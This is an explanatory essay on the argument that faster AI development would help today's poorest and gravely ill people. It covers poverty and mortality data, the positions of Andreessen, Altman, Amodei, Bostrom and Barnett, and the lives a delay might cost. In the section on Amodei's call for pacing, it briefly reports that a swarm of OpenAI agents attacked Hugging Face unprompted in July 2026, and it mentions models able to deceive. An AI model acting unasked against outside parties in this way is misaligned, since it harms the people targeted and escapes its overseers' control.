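# Helping today's worst-off as an argument for faster AI development

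## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up medical research, help farmers and firms produce more, and bring expert advice to places with few doctors. It could also do serious harm, and some researchers, company heads and campaigners therefore want its development to go more slowly. One reply to them appeals to the interests of the people who have least. Poor and gravely ill people, the reply goes, will die or stay poor while the cautious wait, so a slower pace harms them most. Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

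1. Advanced AI will relieve disease and poverty.
2. Delaying AI delays that relief.
3. The relief will reach the worst-off.
4. For the worst-off, the relief outweighs the risks that come with speed.
5. The claims of the worst-off have special weight.

Therefore, AI should come faster.

### Who the worst-off are

In this argument, the worst-off are people alive today whose lives are shortest or poorest, chiefly the extremely poor and the gravely ill. The World Bank draws the line of extreme poverty at $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for local prices so that it buys about as much anywhere as $3.00 bought in the United States in 2021. People below the line tend to go without basic needs such as food and shelter (Mahler, *Extreme Poverty*, 2026). About one in ten people, or 811 million, live below it in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). That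 figure is a nowcast, an estimate for the present year made before household surveys can confirm it. Older counts used a lower line. The bank raised it from $2.15 in June 2025, which added 125 million people to the total without anyone becoming poorer (Our World in Data, 2025).

The trend in extreme poverty matters to the argument as much as the number of people affected. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* overview, around 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990. Growth in East and South Asia accounted for most of the decline since then, without advanced AI. But the share of people in extreme poverty has not changed since 2019, and the World Bank projects that the number will be higher in 2030 than today unless growth per person picks up. Someone arguing for patience in 2005 could point out that the poor were already gaining quickly, which is harder to do now.

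More than half of the extremely poor live in nine economies. The World Bank projects that by 2030, 87 percent will live in Sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict and weak government, or in both. Under a higher poverty line of $8.30 a day, 3.7 billion people are poor, nearly half of humanity.

No such line defines the gravely ill, and many of them are not poor. A cancer patient in Toronto and a subsistence farmer in Niger are both among the worst-off in this sense, though they need different things from AI. It is also unclear what makes a life "short". *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) distinguishes several measures, including the years a person has left, the years already lived, and the total. A 78-year-old woman with a terminal illness is among the worst-off by years left but fairly fortunate by years lived.

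### What each premise claims

The promise of relief in premise 1 rests on two rather different kinds of AI. The first is described in *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time. It would outdo human scientists, and Amodei guesses it would make discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubts that the speed-up could reach a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. He thinks this progress might bring prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, the end of most cancer, and a doubling of the human lifespan, though he expects the list to be wrong in its details.

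The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) describes the other, much more modest kind of AI, which includes tools that help doctors diagnose patients, farmers choose crops and governments collect taxes. The bank's economists think these tools could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments close the gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

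Premise 2, that delaying AI delays the relief, holds only where a lack of AI is what limits relief. If a drug must still go through trials, or a village has no electricity, delaying AI by a year may delay relief by less than a year. According to the World Bank, nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. A school that gets its first connection in 2032 loses nothing if a good AI tutor is ready in 2030 instead of 2028. Medicine may be different. Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect could go from start to finish in about a year. If he is right, the pace of discovery is what limits cures, and a delay in AI would delay them by almost as long.

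Premise 3 concerns whether the relief, if it arrives, would reach the worst-off. Amodei is optimistic about biology but less sure about this. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would get to even the poorest countries within five to ten years, and he is less confident that AI could bring those countries rapid growth. The World Bank's economists warn that without deliberate action AI could widen the gaps between countries. The premise is much easier to satisfy for the Toronto cancer patient, since a nearby hospital would probably offer a new treatment soon after regulators approved it.

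Premise 4 compares the deaths and hardship that an earlier arrival would prevent with the harms that haste makes more likely, so it needs an estimate of each. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. The harms of haste range from misuse and lost jobs to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. The comparison depends on how much of this danger a delay would remove. If waiting five years left the danger unchanged, the worst-off would gain nothing from the wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds and holds that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. If he is right, a delay could reduce the risk, but only if developers use the time well.

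Premise 5 links what is good for the worst-off to what everyone should do. Suppose the early arrival of advanced AI would be best for the very poor and the very ill, but comfortable, healthy people would do better to wait. Under Premise 5, the interests of the worst-off should get more than equal weight in this conflict.

### The weak version and the strong version

The first three premises are enough for the weak version of the argument: delay allows deaths and hardship that an earlier benefit would have prevented, and anyone who proposes a delay must take them into account. The strong version adds that this harm outweighs whatever the delay achieves, so caution is wrong. That version also requires premise 4.

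A person can hold the weak version and still want AI to slow down. Amodei (2026) is close to this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, a clear example of the harm delay can do. He writes that failing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits", but he also calls building it too fast reckless and asks developers to slow the rate at which their models improve.

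The strong version also varies in how much caution it rules out. Evidence that a thirty-year halt would be a disaster for the poor does little to show that a six-month halt would be. The case for speed also need not cover every stage of development. Bostrom's paper, which considers the question for people alive today, often favours fast development followed by a short wait before full deployment.

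### Three things "slower" can mean

Calls for caution differ in what they would slow, and so in what they would cost a poor or sick person.

A pause on frontier training stops developers from building systems more capable than those they have. The worst-off lose whatever only stronger systems could have discovered, and they lose it some years later, when the discovery would have reached them. Pacing is milder and deliberately slows development. Amodei proposes pacing. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* describes a plan for common limits among companies, and later some form of international agreement, with no shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among Amodei's later proposals a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

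*Delaying release* means that a developer or a government keeps an existing system from the public, usually to test it. The benefits are nearer than in a training pause, so each month of waiting may do more harm. But the developer can still let a few medical researchers use the system during the delay, so part of the relief can go ahead.

Some rules restrict AI tools that people already use. A health ministry might forbid a chatbot that gives medical advice, or a regulator might impose checks that a small maker of farming apps cannot afford. The people who rely on the tool lose it at once. Such rules are usually meant to prevent errors, bias or privacy breaches, and have little to do with catastrophe.

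The distinction between restricting AI tools and pausing frontier training matters for the poor. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, because they can adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions. If so, a poor farmer would lose more in the next few years from a rule against the app on her phone than from a pause in frontier training. A long pause could still hurt her later, if the cheap tools of 2035 would have been cut-down versions of large models that were never trained. The cures Amodei hopes for depend directly on frontier models. Advocates on both sides conflate the two policies. The prospect of a Kenyan clinic losing its diagnostic software is an objection to restricting tools, but it takes further argument to make it an objection to a training pause.

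### Four moral views

Premises 4 and 5 rest on ethical views that philosophers have developed in some detail. Prioritarianism and sufficientarianism are about how much a person's benefit should count, while the person-affecting and impersonal views are about which people to count at all.

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bostrom gives the example of a hundred-dollar bill that should go to a poor person even if a rich person, who is out of cash and needs a taxi home, would benefit just as much from it. The benefits are equal in this example because money usually does more good for poor people, and someone who rejects prioritarianism can favour them for that reason alone.

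In a made-up example of the weighting, an early date for AI gives ten badly-off people 5 units of welfare each, but its greater danger takes 1 unit from each of ninety comfortable people. Without weighting, the early date is worse, because 50 units are gained and 90 are lost. If each unit counts triple when it goes to the badly off, the early date is better by 150 to 90, and any weight above 1.8 gives the same verdict. The weight also applies to losses, so if the danger fell mainly on the ten, counting their units triple would make the early date look worse.

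Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters most is bringing people up to a level that is enough. A sufficientarian would lift one family above $3.00 a day rather than give a larger sum to a family that already lives comfortably. How many people get this priority depends on where "enough" is set, since 811 million people fall below one World Bank line and 3.7 billion below another. The view also implies that some of the promised benefits of AI matter more than others. Ending malaria would bring many people up to a sufficient life, whereas extending healthy lifespan from 80 years to 150 would mostly help people who, by ordinary standards, already have enough.

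Someone with a person-affecting view, as the term is used here, judges a choice only by how it affects people who already exist. On this view, it is a loss if a ten-year delay in AI development means that a patient alive today dies of her cancer, but not if people who would have been born in 2200 never exist. Someone with an impersonal view considers all the lives a choice leads to, including those of people not yet born. They might accept ten more years of today's diseases for a small cut in the chance of extinction, because extinction would prevent very many future lives.

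A prioritarian or a sufficientarian can hold either the person-affecting or the impersonal view. The argument for speed is most natural when it combines prioritarianism with the person-affecting view, as Bostrom does in one part of his paper. The impersonal view gives today's poor the same weight, but it also counts the interests of a much larger number of people.

Each premise turns on a different question:

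| Premise | Question at issue | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will relieve disease and poverty | How large are the gains in health, and does AI create or destroy livelihoods? | How many lives a delay costs; AI, jobs and growth in poor countries |
| 2. Delaying AI delays the relief | How much does a year's wait cost, and what has caution cost before? | How many lives a delay costs; Past cases of costly caution |
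| 3. The relief will reach the worst-off | How long do new technologies take to arrive, and what stops existing ones? | How long new technologies take to reach poor countries; Why existing cures and tools do not reach the poor; AI, jobs and growth in poor countries |
| 4. For them it outweighs the risks | What chance of catastrophe is worth accepting, and who would suffer most from one? | Weighing speed against catastrophe for people alive today; Whether an AI catastrophe would fall hardest on the poor |
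| 5. Their claims have special weight | Do future people have claims that compete, and what do the worst-off themselves ask for? | The reply from future generations; What people and governments in poorer countries want |
| Weak or strong conclusion | Which version do advocates defend, and which do the premises support? | Who has made the argument since 2023; What the argument establishes and what would settle the rest |

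## Who has made the argument since 2023

Most people who defend faster AI as a way to help those who suffer argue from the benefits to everyone, or to patients, rather than to the poor in particular. They assume that what helps everyone will also reach the worst-off. Amodei is the main exception, and he now wants AI development to slow down.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen made the argument bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Andreessen helped to build an early web browser and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies. He is an accelerationist, meaning someone who wants to speed up technological development. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen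 says* (2023), Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, listened to his views, and Andreessen was due at Schumer's next forum on AI.

The comparison with murder works only if the AI would have arrived in time, prevented the deaths, and not caused as many others. Andreessen gives examples of deaths that AI could prevent, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war, but does not estimate how many or how soon. He does not discuss deaths that AI might cause, and he counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. A columnist at Fortune (2023) asked about those deaths. If blocking a rescue is murder, rushing out a system that kills people should be murder too, so the word does not help anyone choose between the two errors.

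The same columnist doubted that anyone was seriously asking for slower AI in science and medicine, and a writer at 404 Media called Andreessen's target a strawman. That complaint is weaker now, because some people want to slow the systems that Amodei expects to make the discoveries. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) answers differently in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, pointing out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, researchers would still have today's, which she thinks could transform medicine by themselves. She may be right, but that is about as hard to check as Andreessen's claim about future models.

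Andreessen argues that technology will benefit everyone, and his case for the poor is economic. He credits markets with lifting vast numbers of people out of poverty, and he expects technology to lower prices until most goods cost almost nothing. He quotes Andy Warhol's remark that the President and the poorest American drink the same Coca-Cola, and adds that the same is true of the browser, the smartphone and the chatbot. His argument that the benefits will reach the worst-off is reasonable for goods that cost little to copy. A chatbot may reach a village with a phone signal quite soon. But surgery requires a surgeon and a working hospital wherever it is done, and a lower price still excludes people who cannot pay it.

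Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces. Andreessen concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of fifty to one. But Nordhaus studied the American economy, and his estimate doesn't show how the other 98 percent is shared, which determines whether a farmer in Niger gets any of it.

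### Altman and abundant computing

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he promised tutors for every child, better health care and shared prosperity. These promises were for everyone, but one passage concerns the poor. Altman warned that if the world built too few chips and too little energy supply, AI would be scarce, countries would fight over it, and it would become mostly a tool for rich people. A year later, in *Abundant Intelligence*, he imagined that ten gigawatts of computing power might find a cure for cancer or give every student on earth a tutor. He proposed building more capacity so that no one would have to choose between them.

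This version is mostly about the supply of computing. It supports the claim that AI could be cheap enough for poor people to use, since scarce computing would go to whoever paid most. Altman assumes that a large enough data centre would find the cure, and he does not say how the tutor would reach a school without reliable electricity. OpenAI sells access to the models and needs investors to pay for the data centres that the essays call for.

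By September 2026 Altman had changed his position. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him agreeing with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and calling this a primary topic of recent discussions inside OpenAI.

### "Machines of Loving Grace"

People in these debates usually describe the benefits of AI in a phrase or two, such as "curing disease". A writer in Arena Magazine complained about this and called Amodei's 2024 essay one of the most concrete attempts to do better. The essay also devotes a section to poverty, which neither Andreessen nor Altman does.

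Amodei begins by explaining why he had said so little about AI's benefits before. He writes that AI companies that talk about them can sound like propagandists, and he thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", or promoting what you own. He also thinks market forces will bring most of the benefits anyway, while the size of the risks depends on what people do. If so, a person who wants to help the sick adds little by pushing for more speed, and may add more by working on safety. Amodei gives the fullest account of what the poor and sick stand to gain from AI, but he was not arguing for acceleration.

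Accelerationists can still draw on the essay. Amodei dates all his predictions from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and able to run as millions of copies, so a later arrival would push all of them back. He does not draw this conclusion himself.

Amodei begins his discussion of poverty by distinguishing between inventing a cure and eradicating a disease. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in Sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States. If AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones, he writes, "we should view that as a terrible moral failure". He has doubts about growth because the economy depends on people and institutions, and intelligence cannot easily get around them. The obstacles he names are corruption, weak institutions and governments that may not want AI advice. He also worries that people will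 refuse the new treatments, and that those who refuse may be the least able to judge what is good for them.

His best argument that the health gains will reach the poorest is about logistics. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it, and a one-dose vaccine would remove much of that difficulty. Some measures need almost no delivery, so even a country with few clinics could benefit. Health workers could release mosquitoes carrying a bacterium that stops them from transmitting disease, or scientists could use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population, to wipe the mosquitoes out. The argument applies to infectious diseases like malaria but not to cancer, where someone must diagnose and treat each patient.

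In the section on biology, Amodei writes that medicines, once developed, "generally are successfully deployed and used", but in the section on poverty he concedes that many existing health measures have not yet reached the whole world. The first remark fits rich countries much better than poor ones. His guess that about half of the benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years depends on better delivery there than in the past.

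He describes what he calls a dream scenario, in which developing countries grow 20 percent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI advice, and half from technologies that spread by themselves, as mobile phones did in Africa. He writes that this would bring Sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, an income of $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten. Only the ten-year figure is close to China's, and population growth would lower both. The precedent he cites is growth of about 10 percent a year in several East Asian economies in the late twentieth century, half the rate in his scenario. He says that none of this would happen by default, and that automation may make growth harder for countries that have not yet industrialised.

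### Writers who speak for people alive now

Writers interested in moral philosophy have also made the argument, many of them on internet forums. Matthew Barnett, a researcher, has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do the most good with their time and money, that delaying AI would deprive people alive today of medical advances that could save them. Bostrom analyzes the same trade-off more formally in his paper on timing.

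These writers argue for premises that Andreessen and Altman assume. They hold that people alive today should count for more than people who may live later, or at least that they matter enough that delay is a serious loss, and they weigh the danger of AI against the gains. They pay less attention to whether a treatment would reach a poor country. They focus on everyone, rich or poor, who will otherwise grow old and die, and include most of the worst-off as part of that group. Barnett also has a stake in speed, since in 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, while Bostrom runs no AI company.

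### Amodei asks for more time

Amodei changed his emphasis during 2026. In January he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he recalled his hopes of 2024 and then turned to the dangers. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his call for pacing.

In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within the next five to ten years. His 2024 forecast for medicine had also been five to ten years, but counted from the arrival of powerful AI. In the 2026 essay he mentions his own early-stage cancer, which doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He also argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

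He clearly thinks the wait would do harm, but where he proposes it he doesn't estimate how many lives or how much income would be lost. The essay's opening list of benefits, which runs from cures and growth to abundance and democracy, doesn't name the poor either, though the November 2026 sequel does mention poverty reduction. His earlier guesses allow a rough estimate of what the poorest would lose. He guessed that half of the health benefits would take five to ten years, so a two-year delay would make that seven to twelve, assuming everything slips by the full two years.

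Amodei thinks slower progress is now worth the delay to cures because researchers could use the time to make AI somewhat safer. He writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so there was little to study. In his view, researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about how alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) goes wrong. He also argues that the danger has changed. AI now helps to build its successors, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, although no one had asked them to.

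Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential without arguing for it. The complaint applies better to the 2026 essays than to the 2024 essay, in which Amodei argued for it at length.

The slowdown Anthropic has adopted is short. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using that model to improve future ones, and Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughable. He had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 50, and now thinks 85 would have been closer. A slowdown of a year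 or two remains a hope. The delays adopted or proposed so far last weeks or months, so the harm they could do to the poor is correspondingly small.

### The charge of self-interest

Some critics suspect that concern for the poor is mainly a pretext. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, Gary Marcus accused Andreessen of lacking respect for people less wealthy than himself and mocked his dislike of the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030, the first of which is to end poverty. Andreessen does list the goals, along with "existential risk", among the names of a "demoralization campaign". He would say that planners fail the poor and markets help them. That view is coherent, but it is also convenient for an investor, since nearly everything he recommends for the poor would benefit technology companies too.

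Heads of AI companies have a strong financial motive to believe that speed saves lives. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing for dominance ahead of share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Rodriguez adds that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over its customers, investors and researchers.

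But critics have made the same charge against the call to slow down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* holds that pacing would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals, who could not afford to comply with the rules, and notes ties between Anthropic and the outside evaluators Amodei favours. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), from the partisan conservative blog Hot Air, makes a similar case and says Anthropic has just listed its shares at a value of about $1.5 trillion. A writer at Quartz had already called the January essay a "positioning statement". Amodei is aware of the problem, and names AI companies themselves as a source of risk in the essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

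If a financial motive were enough to refute a proposal, it would refute both speeding up and slowing down AI development, often because the same company could profit from either. For this reason or a similar one, the blogger Alberto sets motive aside in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* and judges Amodei's proposal as if it were sincere. That seems right as a rule for judging arguments. For example, whether a one-dose vaccine would make malaria easier to eradicate does not depend on who points it out.

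When Andreessen writes that AI can fix scores of common causes of death, or Amodei that it could cure most major diseases in a decade, the reader is relying partly on the speaker's judgement. It is reasonable to trust that judgement less when the speaker gets richer if people believe him. Most of the argument's claims about AI's future abilities rest on this kind of testimony, whereas its claims about how medicines reach poor countries can mostly be checked against decades of evidence from people with no financial stake.

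### Words and money

Someone who gives the worst-off special weight has reason to do more for them than oppose regulation, but Andreessen's manifesto contains no programme for poor countries and rejects a universal basic income. In 2024 Amodei wrote that AI companies and governments would both have to do their part for the developing world, but he named no sum. He has since been somewhat more specific. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and he praises programmes that saved millions of lives in poor countries. The pledge does not reserve any share for those countries. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, he promises financial backing for a framework to deal with job displacement, which would help people who lose work to AI.

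OpenAI's largest promise is to patients. When the company restructured in October 2025, its foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks. A much smaller programme is aimed at the global poor. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced Horizon1000, which puts $50 million in money, technology and support into bringing AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them in Africa by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. The programme relies on AI tools that already exist, so a pause in frontier training would not stop it.

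## How many lives a delay costs

People who argue for faster AI development often start from the number of people who die each day. Bostrom's figure is 170,000, or about 62 million a year. Down To Earth reports that the Global Burden of Disease study estimated 60.1 million deaths worldwide in 2023, or about 165,000 a day. A writer on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, used 150,000 a day. These figures include all deaths, but a delay in AI would cause only those that AI would have prevented.

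Bostrom assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could lower everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, 5.6 million of the world's eight billion people would still die each year, about 56 million fewer than now. Bostrom considers his assumption conservative, since such AI might also prevent many accidents and infections.

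Barnett (2026) writes in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that if AI were delayed by a decade, nearly a billion people would die whom faster medical progress might have saved. At the 2023 rate, about 600 million people die from all causes in ten years. An ageing population will raise that number, but probably not by half within a decade, and Barnett's figure would also require AI to prevent every death from the day it arrived.

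### What people die of

The breakdown below comes from Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, and the death counts are calculated from its total of 60.0 million for 2023.

| Cause | Share of deaths | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Heart diseases | 32% | 19 million |
| Cancers | 18% | 11 million |
| Other non-communicable diseases | about 25% | 15 million |
| Infectious diseases | about 14% | 8 million |
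| Maternal, newborn and nutritional causes | 3.6% | 2 million |
| Accidents, suicide, violence and other causes | about 7% | 4 million |

About 4.67 million of the people who died in 2023, roughly one in thirteen, were under five. Cancer and heart disease, which dominate the table, cause few deaths at that age. In 2019, infections such as pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria killed 2.2 million young children, and disorders around birth killed another 1.9 million.

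People of all ages in poor countries are much more likely to die of infections, childbirth and malnutrition than people in rich countries. When Our World in Data compares people of the same age, countries with high death rates from infections also tend to have high death rates from non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer. Poor health care makes both kinds of disease more deadly.

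These numbers are least certain where the worst-off live. Many poor countries lack the doctors and records to certify deaths, so researchers rely on statistical models and on "verbal autopsies", in which they ask relatives about the dead person's symptoms. Researchers also assign each death a single cause, though many people die with several illnesses.

### Which deaths need new discoveries

Existing tools such as vaccines, basic medicines, rehydration treatment, food supplements and newborn care would save a large share of the children who now die. The gap between rich and poor countries is widest for newborns. According to the BBC's *What do the people of the world die from?*, fewer than one baby in 1,000 dies in the first 28 days of life in Japan, compared with just under one in 20 in some of the poorest countries. At Japan's rate, those countries would avoid about 49 in every 50 of their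 newborn deaths. This would require trained midwives and working hospitals, which are harder to supply than a drug, but no new discoveries.

Infections and maternal, newborn and nutritional conditions kill about 10.6 million people a year. That is a rough guide to how many deaths existing tools could prevent, but some infections still need better medicines, such as the one-dose malaria vaccine Amodei hopes for. The figure also leaves out many deaths from heart disease and cancer that existing tools could prevent, since high blood pressure, smoking and air pollution each contribute to millions of deaths a year, and infections cause some cancers.

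New discoveries matter most for diseases that doctors can slow but not cure, including many cancers and Alzheimer's. Bostrom imagines therapies that destroy every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy, or regrow the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost.

The risk of death from many diseases rises steeply with age. In France in 1999, people in their early sixties died of respiratory diseases at almost 440 times the rate of people in their early twenties. Because so many risks rise together, curing one disease leaves an old person at risk from the others, so a woman of 85 who survives cancer may die of heart failure at 87. Curing all cancer would therefore save far fewer years of life than the figure of 11 million deaths suggests, and preventing 56 million deaths a year would require treatments for ageing itself.

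Heart disease belongs under all of these headings. A man of 50 in Lagos may die of a stroke because nobody treated his blood pressure, while a woman of 90 in Lyon may die despite the best care available. New drugs discovered by a frontier model would help her more than him. This weakens the argument for speed when it is about the extremely poor, but not when it is about gravely ill people who already have good doctors.

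### How much AI could shorten medical research

Medicine moves slowly partly because it has few researchers. A post on Planned Obsolescence notes that tens of thousands of people work on problems like disease and cheap energy, and that every field has useful questions nobody is studying. If AI could do the work of human scientists, hundreds of millions of digital researchers could study them. On this view, someone who would otherwise expect a cure for cancer in 2200 should think there is a good chance of one within years of such AI being developed.

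A commenter on the post replied that the number of researchers is often not what limits medical progress. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine very quickly, and most of the wait was for human trials, manufacturing and distribution. Another commenter agreed but thought this changed little. If AI that could do research arrived in 2035, and a cancer cure then took years to test and produce, patients might still have it in 2040 instead of 2200.

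The second commenter also suggested that AI might find ways to verify drugs without human trials. That is much more speculative, because regulators would have to trust the new method. The obvious way to earn their trust is to compare its predictions with the results of ordinary trials, which take the usual time. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through trials and then take time to spread worldwide.

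Slow trials postpone a cure, but they do not necessarily reduce the harm from delaying AI. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years, and testing, approval and manufacture take another eight. AI that made discovery ten times as fast would cut the total only from 12 years to 8.4. But if that AI arrives a year later, the drug also arrives a year later, however long the trials are.

If laboratories already find more promising drugs than hospitals can test, patients may lose very little from a year without better AI, because the delay mostly shortens the queue for trials. How much patients lose therefore depends on whether promising drugs or trial places are scarcer.

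Even where trial places are scarce, AI could help by picking better drugs to test. If it raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from, say, one in ten to two in ten, the same hospitals would produce twice as many successes without any trial becoming shorter. Amodei's view that trials take so long because most drugs barely work gives some reason to hope for this. The best test is how drugs designed with AI perform in patients, compared with similar drugs found in older ways. Faster laboratory work would not be enough, since drugs found faster may not work any better.

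Barnett sees bottlenecks to medical progress outside medicine. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have led to widespread MRI scanners, he writes, because the machines depended on other industries, including plants that liquefy helium on a large scale. He doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing, and puts his hopes in general-purpose agents that could do work across the economy. If he is right, the eventual gains could be very large, but they would probably build up slowly because people would still have to build the supporting industries.

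### Why slow gains do not make a delay cheap

Over the long run, the number of lives lost to a year's delay does not depend on how fast the benefits of AI build up, so it could be large even if they take decades to do so.

Suppose that AI prevents more deaths each year after it arrives, until the number levels off at B deaths a year. Write b(t) for the number it prevents per year, t years after its arrival. A delay of T years shifts the whole curve later without changing its shape. Up to some distant date H, when both the original and the delayed benefits have levelled off, the loss is:

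∫₀ᴴ b(t) dt − ∫₀ᴴ b(t − T) dt = ∫ from H − T to H of b(t) dt = T × B

The delayed world gets the same benefits as the original world, except those from the last T years before H, when benefits have levelled off at B a year. A one-year delay therefore loses one year of benefits at that level, whether they take two years or sixty to reach it. If AI eventually ended all cancer deaths, a one-year delay would mean about 11 million more deaths. On Bostrom's assumption about mortality, it would mean about 56 million. If the benefits never levelled off, the loss would keep growing as H moved later.

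The speed of the rise determines who bears the loss. If a benefit rises in a straight line to B over 40 years, a one-year delay reduces the total benefit over the first 20 years from 5 B to about 4.51 B. That is a loss of about 0.49 B out of a total loss of B, so about half of the loss comes more than 20 years after AI would have arrived. The table repeats this calculation for other cases, again with a one-year delay and a steady rise.

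| Time for benefits to reach the plateau | Share of loss in first 2 years | In first 5 years | In first 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 30% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 years | 15% | 45% | 100% |
| 40 years | 4% | 11% | 49% |

For people with two years to live, the harm from a one-year delay depends almost entirely on how quickly the benefits grow. If the benefits take five years to reach their plateau, the delay matters a great deal to these patients. If they take 40, these patients would probably die with or without the delay, and most of the loss would fall on people who are healthy today or not yet born.

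Any child who dies before the age of five, more than five years after AI arrives, was not alive when it arrived. With a 40-year rise, at least 89 percent of the young children who would die because of a delay therefore do not exist yet. On a strict person-affecting view, these deaths do not count against the delay. A defender of speed who cares most about malaria in infants thus has reason to count future people, and may then also have to count the people who would never live if humanity went extinct.

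Among people who die at older ages, the share not yet born today grows much more slowly. Someone who is 40 when AI arrives will be 70 thirty years later, and could still benefit from treatments that come then. Economists have also found that poor countries adopt new technologies later than rich ones. This lag would make AI's benefits build up more slowly for poor people, so more of their loss from a delay would come later.

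T × B can overstate the deaths a policy would cause if T is taken to be the length of the pause in training. T is the delay in the benefits, which may be much shorter. If one company waits six weeks while its rivals carry on, treatments may arrive on almost the same date. Even a pause that binds everyone could delay the benefits by less than its own length. Bostrom points out that hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. He lists this as a danger, but it would also recover some of the lost time. If ordinary research finds a cure before the delayed AI would have, patients wait only until then.

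### Tools already built

Since a pause in frontier training leaves existing systems running, it costs T times only the part of B that needs stronger models.

A commenter on Barnett's essay added that most of AI's contributions to science so far seem to have come from AI systems for biology, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Most of the worry has been about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The commenter suggested that developers could in theory slow down work on language models while speeding up the biological tools.

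Barnett replied that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can replace human workers in many jobs. He added that what makes such agents useful is also what makes people fear them, so no one can remove the danger without losing much of the benefit. Commenters on the Planned Obsolescence post had raised similar objections. One wrote that much of what people hope for from AI requires systems far beyond today's, and that language models may be the way to get them. Slower progress on general models would also hold back the smaller tools that developers make from them.

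Specialised systems have dangers too. Another commenter on the blog post argued that an AI as good at viral genomes as OpenAI's GPT-4 is at language would threaten human civilisation. A policy that slowed chatbots and sped up every biological model might therefore increase the risk of engineered pandemics.

Specialised tools could also lower the risk of dying during a delay. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years, without full deployment of human-level AI. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, because the wait would carry a smaller risk of death than ten years does now. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, but the likelihood matters a good deal for his case for speed. It also matters for the commenter's proposal, which depends on what specialised tools can achieve.

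### Harm or forgone benefit

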